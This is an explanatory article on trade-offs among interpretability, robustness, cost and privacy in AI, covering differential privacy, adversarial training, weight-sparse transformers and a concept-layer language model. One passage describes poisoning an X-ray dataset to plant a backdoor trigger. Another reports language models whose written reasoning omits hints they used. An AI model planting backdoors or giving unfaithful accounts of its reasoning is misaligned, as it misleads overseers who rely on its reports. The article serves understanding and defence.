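# Interpretable, robust, affordable and private AI: whether the four goals can be met together

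## The four goals, how each is measured, and what counts as a trade-off

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their behaviour mostly from examples, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. People judge them first by capability, which is how well they do their tasks, as measured by accuracy, loss or benchmark scores. Users, regulators and research funders also want four other things. Interpretability means that people can find out how a system arrives at its outputs. Robustness means that the system keeps working when its inputs or training data are faulty or hostile. Affordability means that organisations other than the richest can pay for it. Privacy means that it does not expose the data of the people it learned from or the people who use it. These demands often arrive together. For instance, the *Report on NSF Sponsored Workshop on AI-Enabled Scientific Revolution*,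 by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, called for progress on all four after a workshop at the US National Science Foundation in March 2023.

Whether one AI system can meet all four goals depends partly on mathematics and partly on money. The question can't be answered until each goal is clearly defined. "Robustness" alone covers at least three separate properties, and a model can have one without the others.

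### Training and using a neural network

A hospital might use a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an image $x$, a long list of pixel brightnesses, into a probability for each diagnosis. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights together are the network's parameters, written $\theta$, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless.

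Training improves them step by step. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences for machine learning affect one another, set out the standard recipe. For each training record, an image $x$ with its correct label $y$, the computer calculates a loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the average loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

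$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda R(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $R$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely. After many repetitions the loss stops falling. The first phase of training a language model uses the same procedure, where $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next word fragment.

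Developers measure accuracy on test records kept out of training. If the network does much better on its training records than on the test records, it has overfitted. Overfitting is a defect in capability, and it also matters for privacy, because a model that behaves differently on its training records reveals which records those were.

When the trained model is in use, its parameters stay fixed and each input passes through the layers once. Outsiders with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while those with white-box access hold the parameters and can inspect the activations. Many claims about security and privacy are true for only one of these groups.

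### Two senses of "transformative"

Funders and forecasters often attach these goals to "transformative AI", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The strict sense comes from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as potential future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser complained that most readers took this to mean something smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution far exceeded the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. He noted that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" typically mean much smaller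 changes.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clarify this by defining three levels, all of which require practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution, so this top level corresponds to Karnofsky's definition.

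Economists have mostly studied AI at a large scale. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume AI that matches or exceeds people across virtually all cognitive domains. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the same three economists, sets the threshold for transformative AI at productivity growth of at least three to five times historical averages, according to Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025). In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US output grows by 15% a year. They attach no probability to this scenario, and they describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted.

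Research funders use "transformative" more loosely. In *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the British public research funder UKRI invites "potentially transformative, highly novel, fundamental research" on explainable AI. A companion call, *Transformative sustainable AI technologies (Grant)*, applies the word to technology that would make AI more efficient, robust and maintainable. UKRI uses "transformative" to mean the opposite of "incremental", and to describe the research project rather than society. It does not expect such projects to produce a new model within two years. The German innovation agency SPRIND comes closer to the strict sense in *New and Alternative Paths to AI / TAI / AGI* (2025), which names transformative AI as a destination alongside artificial general intelligence.

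Work can easily be transformative in one sense but not the other. A cheap and accurate way to explain X-ray classifiers would be transformative research by UKRI's standard but would not change economic growth. Karnofsky's definition also does not require transformative AI to be interpretable, robust, affordable or private.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly find out how a model produces its outputs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the hospital adds a component that writes a sentence justifying each diagnosis, and trains it on sentences written by radiologists. Its sentences will come to read like a radiologist's, but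 nothing makes them reflect what the classifier computed. Such an explanation may be worse than none, since doctors will act on it.

The hospital could do this in several ways. Post-hoc explanation starts from a finished model that wasn't designed to be understood. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. A linear probe is a small linear classifier that predicts a property, such as the patient's age, from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Duddu and colleagues distinguish explanations by what the user receives, which can be scores for the influence of each part of the input, a list of the training records that most shaped an output, or the smallest change to the input that would have produced a more favourable result.

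Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that all of these tools approximate the model from outside. A probe can find the patient's age in the activations even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

A developer can instead constrain the structure or the training of the model so that people can read its workings, which makes it interpretable by design. The oldest examples are additive models, in which

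$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

so that anyone can plot the contribution $f_i$ of each input separately. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages: one part turns the X-ray into human concepts ("fluid in the left lung: 0.8"), and another part computes the diagnosis from those concepts alone. Gao and colleagues offer a causal test for the category. The readable components must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. Some hybrids add a side channel around the concepts to preserve performance. Gao and colleagues still count them as interpretable by design, though part of the computation now bypasses what people can read.

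Another possible explanation of a language model's answer is its chain of thought, the readable reasoning it writes first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this reasoning as a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions: changing a step can change the answer, the answer really comes from the written steps, the steps disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. The last condition is an odd fit with the others because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, as the paper concedes.

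The conditions often fail in practice. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table for approximate sums with a separate calculation, but the explanation it produced was the digit-by-digit carrying taught in school. In another test, researchers slipped an answer into the prompt and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. It did about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, and this kind of test may overstate the problem. But when Barez and colleagues used a language model to help classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, they found that 217 based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning.

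Kumar and colleagues observed in 2023 that explainability had no universally accepted measure, and researchers are still proposing definitions of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a usable definition, which is relative to a family of interventions (specified ways of altering the input or the activations) and a tolerance $\xi$. The explanation must predict the effect of each intervention to within $\xi$ (agreement), and the model must have encountered such altered states in training (validity).

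Suppose an explanation attributes 0.30 of the pneumonia probability to a white patch in the left lung. A tester blanks out the patch, and the probability falls by 0.28. The two figures differ by 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the explanation meets the agreement criterion. But if the network was not trained on blanked-out scans, the test is not valid, because the fall may only reflect erratic behaviour on unfamiliar images.

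### Robustness

Evasion robustness is correct behaviour on inputs that someone has altered to cause an error while the model is in use. The usual measure is the worst-case loss under a bounded change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The attacker may add any change $\delta$ to the input as long as its size, $\|\delta\|$, does not exceed the budget $r$. For images, researchers often define the size as the largest change to any single pixel. Even with a small budget, changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. For example, if a model computes a linear score over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who may shift each pixel by only 0.02 can shift the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which may well be enough to change the model's output from "pneumonia" to "healthy".

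Adversarial training puts this worst case inside the training objective. The computer looks for the most damaging $\delta$ for each example and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered example:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le r}\ \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

Nobody can try every $\delta$ on a deep network, so researchers measure robustness with attacks and certificates. An attack that finds a damaging change proves that the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a particular model and input, the worst case is no worse than some limit. If a paper reports 60% accuracy under attack without a certificate, that figure is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower it.

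Poisoning robustness means that a model behaves correctly even when someone has deliberately corrupted some of its training data. An attacker might add a few hundred scans to the hospital's collection, each with a small mark in the corner and the label "healthy". The trained network then classifies any marked scan as healthy and behaves normally on the rest. This is called a backdoor, and an ordinary test set will not reveal it because none of the test scans have the mark. A natural measure of poisoning robustness is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing up to $k$ of the $n$ training records.

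Inputs can also change without an attacker. If the hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older, the model receives data from a different distribution than the one it learned from. Engineers test for such shifts with data from other hospitals, years or machines, but the results hold only for the shifts they tested. A guarantee against evasion helps little here because it covers only changes within the budget $r$, and a new scanner may brighten every pixel by far more than that.

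### Cost

Affordability is the least mysterious of the goals, yet comparisons of it go wrong all the time, because people quote one part of the bill. The whole is roughly

total cost = data + staff + training + (number of queries × cost per query).

Data costs include collection and labelling, and an image classifier can need millions of labelled pictures. Staff costs cover engineers and often the specialists who label scans or check explanations. Training and running a model both use hardware time and electricity. UKRI's call on sustainable AI also includes carbon, water and scarce materials, much of which does not appear in the developer's accounts.

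Which method is more affordable often depends on how costs are split between training and running the model. If one privacy method added £1 million to training and another added a tenth of a penny to each query, the second would cost £100,000 at 100 million queries and £10 million at 10 billion. A hospital with the lower volume and a global chatbot company with the higher one could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which method is more affordable.

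Prices also fall over time, so a cost in pounds goes out of date faster than a count of computing operations. The comparison must hold capability fixed, because a model that is half the price but makes twice as many errors is a different product.

### Privacy

Two groups of people have data at stake. The first is the patients whose scans the hospital used for training. A network may memorise one of those scans, meaning that it depends heavily on that scan. For classifiers, Duddu and colleagues measure memorisation as the probability that the model labels a record correctly when that record was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. With probabilities of 95% and 40%, the score is 0.55. Models that generate text or images sometimes reproduce memorised data almost verbatim. Even without recovering a record, an attacker may be able to find out whether it was in the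 training data, which is called membership inference. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, that alone discloses the patient's diagnosis.

An attack that fails proves little, since the next one may succeed. Differential privacy (DP) gives a limit that holds against every attack. Let $M$ be the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $O$ of possible results,

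$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

In this formula, $\delta$ conventionally stands for a small probability, though earlier it stood for a change to an image. Epsilon limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. Delta lets the probability exceed that limit by an amount that practitioners keep tiny.

With $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Suppose an attacker's test would have a 1% probability of picking Anna out as a patient if her scan were not in the data. Including her scan can raise that probability to at most about 7.4%, plus delta. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit would be about 1.1%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing for an outcome like this one, though actual attacks may fall well short of the limit.

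The guarantee covers only the difference that one record makes. If the model reveals that smokers have more lung disease, anyone who knows that Anna smokes can infer that she is at higher risk, whether or not her scan was in the data.

The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise before every training step. Limiting the gradient caps how much even a very unusual scan can change the parameters, and the noise hides whatever effect the scan still has.

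What if Anna has several scans in the collection? The definition extends to $k$ records by repetition. Swap one record at a time, moving from $D$ through intermediate datasets to one that differs from it in $k$ records, and apply the inequality at each step. After two steps the limit is $e^{\varepsilon}(e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta) + \delta$, where $p$ is the probability at the far end. After $k$ steps it is

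$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D^{(k)}) \in O] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

where $D^{(k)}$ is the dataset that differs in $k$ records. This is group privacy, and it weakens fast. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and two scans, Anna's 1% can rise to about 55%. With three scans the factor is about 403 and the limit is practically useless. A published epsilon therefore means little until one knows whether "one record" stands for one scan or for one patient.

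The second group is the people who use the model. If a hospital sends a patient's scan to the model tomorrow, differential privacy in last year's training does not protect that scan. The company that runs the model on its own computers could read it. Private inference uses cryptography or protected hardware to run a model on a user's data without letting the computer's operator read the data. It does not protect Anna, because the model's answers can still contain traces of its training data.

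### The Pareto frontier

Each goal is easy to reach if capability is ignored. A program that answers "healthy" to every X-ray is transparent, unaffected by altered pixels and nearly free, and it reveals nothing about anybody. But it never detects disease, so every comparison should include capability.

When several goals matter at once, there may be no single best model. The best options then form a Pareto frontier, the set in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. All the models and figures in this table are invented.

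| Invented model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Explanations that pass a faithfulness test | Epsilon (lower is better) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 40% | 20 | £1m |
| B | 88% | 55% | 60% | 8 | £4m |
| C | 86% | 50% | 60% | 8 | £5m |
| D | 95% | 58% | 65% | 8 | £4m |

Suppose at first that only A, B and C exist. Nobody should choose C, because B equals or beats it in every column. A and B are both on the frontier of existing models, and the hospital must give up seven points of accuracy and £3 million to move from A to B. With only these models to compare, greater robustness appears to require lower accuracy.

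Then someone builds D, which is as accurate as A, ties with B on epsilon and cost, and beats B on everything else. The seven-point loss of accuracy was therefore specific to A and B, and perhaps due to the skill or data of the people who made B. A stays on the frontier only because it is cheaper, so the remaining trade-off, for now, is between cost and the other goals.

Published comparisons have the same weakness. Careful experimenters hold the data, model size and computing budget fixed and vary only the defence. This isolates the loss caused by one method at one budget, but it cannot prove that every possible method would cause as large a loss, however many models give disappointing results. A single good model does disprove a claim of impossibility, but only at the levels it reaches. D, for example, does not show that 95% accuracy is compatible with 90% under attack.

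### Four kinds of trade-off

No future method can remove some trade-offs, because a theorem forbids it. For example, if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero in the group privacy formula, the factor is 1 for any number of records. The training procedure must then yield the same distribution of models from any two datasets of equal size, whatever they contain, so a model with perfect privacy in this sense has learned nothing from its data. This theorem holds only under its assumptions, so it has no bearing on $\varepsilon = 1$.

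Other trade-offs shrink with more data. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the average of a measurement that lies between 0 and 1. One patient among $n$ can change the average by at most $1/n$, so adding random noise on the scale of $1/(n\varepsilon)$ is enough for differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise scale is 0.01 for 100 patients and 0.0001 for 10,000, at the same level of privacy.

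A third kind of trade-off can be overcome with more computing. Every time adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters, it needs a new search for the most damaging change to each example, so anyone who can pay for the extra computing can use it.

The remaining trade-offs are limits of current methods. For example, Gao and colleagues report that intervening on single components of a model gives faithful results about those components, but that researchers struggle to combine these results into an account of the model's overall behaviour. Nobody has proved that this difficulty is unavoidable, and nobody knows of a budget that would remove it. This label is always provisional because it depends on what people have tried so far.

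The kinds of trade-off can overlap, and how much the difference between them matters in practice depends on the user's situation. For a disease with 300 known patients, a trade-off that disappears at 10,000 records is as unavoidable as one that has been proved mathematically.

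## Does an interpretable model have to be weaker or more expensive?

Many people in machine learning assume that a developer pays for interpretability with capability. The assumption rests on four premises:

1. People can follow a computation only if it has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum over named inputs.
2. A developer who insists on such a form gives up every model that lacks it.
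3. The most accurate model for the task lacks it, and beats every readable model by a margin that matters.
4. No affordable amount of data, computing or ingenuity closes that margin.

The first two are hard to dispute, but they prove less than people think. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models the developer could build, $\mathcal{S}$ the readable ones among them, and $L(f)$ the loss of model $f$ on new records. Since $\mathcal{S}$ is part of $\mathcal{F}$,

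$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{S}} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)$$

The best interpretable model can equal the best model of any kind but cannot beat it. Developers never find the best model of any kind, only the one their data and training method lead them to. That model may overfit, and requiring interpretability can improve it if doing so reduces overfitting. No theorem here shows that interpretable models must be weaker in general. The size of any gap in performance is an empirical question and depends heavily on the kind of data.

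### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denied that the margin is usually large. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) starts from the observation that a finite, noisy dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many models come within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the lowest loss $L^*$. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime:

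$$\mathcal{R}(\tau) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \tau \,\}$$

Rudin argued that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose the hospital tests its models on 300 patients. An accuracy of 85% then has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the hospital can't reliably tell an 85% model from an 84% one and may as well use the one its doctors can read.

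This argument makes an interpretable model only probable. A Rashomon set could hold a billion accurate models that are all unreadable, so we need evidence from real data. Rudin's best-known example uses criminal records from Broward County, Florida. US courts were using COMPAS, a proprietary score that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can check such a list by hand, and it costs nothing to license.

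Rudin limited her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and blood pressure. She also conceded that interpretable models can take a lot of work to build. Finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem, and experts in the subject have to help choose the features. Even where she is right about accuracy, then, an interpretable model can add staff and computing costs.

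Her argument is much weaker for language models. Their input is a string of word fragments, few of which mean much on their own. Arrests depend partly on chance, so no model can predict them very accurately, and a simple model can do as well as any. A language model's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as developers add parameters and text. A language model must also store far more facts than a list of three rules could hold.

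Neural networks can have large Rashomon sets, which are sets of different models with nearly equal accuracy, according to the literature reviewed in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. But the alternatives in these sets may all be just as opaque, so finding out whether a readable language model exists requires building one. Large Rashomon sets are also a problem for post-hoc explanation, because two networks with nearly identical accuracy can yield opposite explanations of the same prediction. Even a faithful explanation may therefore describe an accident of one training run.

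### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to do so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by removing connections in the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer's layers contain neurons, along with attention heads that fetch information from earlier in the text. Both read from and write to a shared list of numbers called channels. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel. This may cause superposition, in which the network spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

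Training starts with a dense transformer that learns to predict the next token (word fragment) of Python code. After every update, the training algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. A milder rule allows only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

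The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They found each circuit by pruning, which gives every node (a neuron, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel) an on/off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. The pruning algorithm adjusts the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on, and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. The researchers measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

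When the sparse and dense models had equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Performance on the task collapsed when the researchers disabled only the circuit, rather than everything outside it, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another registers its type. Ten layers later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A second circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, and it did. An explanation that was only plausible would be unlikely to produce a correct prediction like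 this. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an equally capable dense model, both in training and in use. If computing for a dense model cost £1 million, its sparse equivalent would cost between £100 million and £1 billion, and the cost of each query would rise by the same factor.

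Part of the cost comes from hardware, because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers very fast and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and everything else on the chip performs about 60 trillion. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring, so the researchers believe models of this type can never be as efficient as dense ones. This engineering argument covers one pattern of sparsity and doesn't rule out a more regular pattern that suits the hardware. The researchers also think training methods could be improved, since many neurons in the current models end up doing nothing.

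The trade-off between capability and interpretability depends on what the developer holds fixed. When the total number of parameters was fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, because the network had more places to put the same number of connections. Larger models therefore improved the Pareto frontier, so the loss of capability seen at a fixed size is not inevitable when the model can grow.

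However, the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits bigger. The researchers chose the three circuits they manually analysed because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. More capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

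The team also acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful under a stricter test, which replaces a node's value with any value the node takes in real text instead of freezing it at its average. Drori, who trained his own sparse models, published a critical post in 2026 titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

Because dense models will remain far cheaper, the team also tried using a sparse model to translate a dense one. They trained the two together, with a "bridge" at each layer that converts the activations of one into those of the other. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. If the method scales, a developer could keep using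 the dense model and train a sparse translation of only a few important behaviours, such as deception.

### Reading single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do for one chosen task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested weights one at a time on ordinary text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

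To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere, and $\Delta_f$ the rise that remains after this partial restoration. The share recovered is

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}$$

A rule that applied everywhere would recover the full effect without explaining anything, so the researchers also tested restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply. A rule passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The researchers also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

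On the text that had suggested the rules, 37.3% of the sampled non-zero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 12.0% passed in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. When the researchers required a rule to hold reliably across ten fresh samples of text, the rates fell to 15.0% and 0.4%, so most of the dense model's passes were flukes. (The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the paper's table of results.) The fairest comparison is between two models by Drori with the same architecture and training text, where the rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

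Sparsity therefore helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still lack a reliable short description. The true share of readable weights may be higher, because the rules could only mention nearby words and could not express conditions like "inside an open string". But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The absolute rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the sparse models always had higher rates. A full reading would require millions of candidate rules, because a sparse model of this size has tens of thousands of non-zero weights and the procedure uses 100 candidates for each.

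### A language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs left the network dense in its model, Steerling-8B, and constrained only the step that turns the network's internal state into words. The model has 8 billion parameters and fills in hidden words in blocks of 64 tokens. The results reported for it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, are the developer's own.

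The company first needed labels, so it built Atlas, a pipeline that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text, passage by passage.

In an ordinary language model the last layer produces a list of numbers $h$, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

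$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

The vector $K_i$ belongs to labelled concept $i$, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the concept is present. The part $\hat u$ has the same form but uses concepts that the model found for itself and that carry no label. There are three times as many of these. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Since the score of a token $y$ is a linear function of $\bar h$, it splits exactly:

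$$\text{score}(y) = a + b + c, \qquad a = W_y \cdot \hat k, \quad b = W_y \cdot \hat u, \quad c = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the model's vector for that token. If "goalkeeper" scores 8, a user might find that 5 came from the concept "football", 2 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the residual.

Training minimises four losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

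The first loss is the usual one for predicting words. The concept loss compares the activations $k_i$ with the labels. Because a label covers a whole passage, the loss combines the activations into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. With activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens, that probability is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, which keeps the residual small. The independence loss penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts.

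To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Guide Labs trained two types of small model with and without it, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks. The computing budgets spanned three orders of magnitude. The company concluded that the layer shifts the curve of loss against computing by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty does not grow with scale. The models also scored better on the company's measures of interpretability as computing increased.

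The fitted curves may not hold for much larger models. For the left-to-right models, loss fell in proportion to computing to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. If those trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others. Guide Labs says the difference arises because the smallest interpretable models start with an unusually high loss and have more room to improve. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and only 4% at 8 billion. The estimates are also uncertain. For the fill-in-the-blank models with concepts, the fitted minimum loss is 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47. When the company extended its best curve to Steerling-8B, it predicted a loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72. The results are good evidence that the penalty did not grow sharply over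 the range tested, but much weaker evidence about models far beyond it.

Guide Labs compared its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The figures are average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Model | Before instruction training (7 benchmarks) | After instruction training (6 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
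| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of its rivals, which fits the company's description of "within approximately 10%". After instruction training it scores about 26% below them, which is harder to call competitive. The rivals used 2 to 16 times more computing and different data, so this table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. Measuring that would require a comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer.

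The computing totals also leave out the cost of labelling a trillion tokens, since they count only the network and its concept layer. A developer who reused the labels would avoid most of that cost, but one who needed concepts for a specialised field, such as radiology, might have to pay for new labels.

### Whether the labels drive the output

Training a network to match labels does not guarantee that it will use them. A model could learn to report "football" correctly whenever football comes up, yet choose its words without using that label.

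The concept layer rules out the crudest version of this problem. The labelled concepts are terms in the sum that produces the score, so a change in one changes the score by a known amount. But the sum contains two other terms. Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction training, which sounds as if labels explain most of the output. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ again standing for what the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual add to the score, the formula is

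$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |c|}$$

and it counts unlabelled concepts as explained. If the three terms were 0.2, 6.8 and 1.0, the result would be 0.875, although the labels supplied only 2.5% of the total. The real split may be far better than that, but the published number is compatible with either. A direct test would remove the labelled concepts alone and measure how much worse the model gets.

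Guide Labs tried removing the residual in a smaller model, which forced everything through the concepts, but kept it because the loss of capability was too large. The project was meant to show that interpretability requires giving up almost nothing, but here Guide Labs had to choose between interpretability and capability, and it chose capability.

The activation for a labelled concept can also encode information that the label doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. For example, the activation for "sports" might also encode a person's gender. The explanation would then correctly predict the effect of changing that activation but wrongly describe what it represents. To limit leakage, early training often replaces the model's own activations with the true labels, which contain no hidden information. But the model has to work without labels once it is in use, so Guide Labs phased out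 the replacement, which removed the protection against leakage. The measured overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts later rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

Steering is another way to check whether a concept drives the output. If it does, adding its vector $K_i$ inside the network should make the model write about that concept. In the first trained version this worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never activated at any strength. A language model acting as judge gave the steered text 1.07 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better combination. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Benchmark scores barely changed in a trial of this extra training, so the model became easier to steer with little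 loss of capability. But the training rewarded the model for producing words associated with whichever concept was injected. The improvement therefore shows that labels *can* drive the output, but it is weaker evidence of how far they do so when nobody is steering.

This explanation covers only the last step of the computation. The billions of parameters that decide how strongly "football" is present remain as opaque as in any other model, and Guide Labs does not claim otherwise. The concept layer gives a partial explanation while making the model only modestly weaker or more expensive. Weight sparsity explains much more, but nobody will accept the resulting loss of capability or added expense in a large model.

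### Explaining a finished model

Post-hoc methods explain a model without changing it, so they don't make it less capable. The developer has to pay for computing and staff to use them, and the explanations are incomplete.

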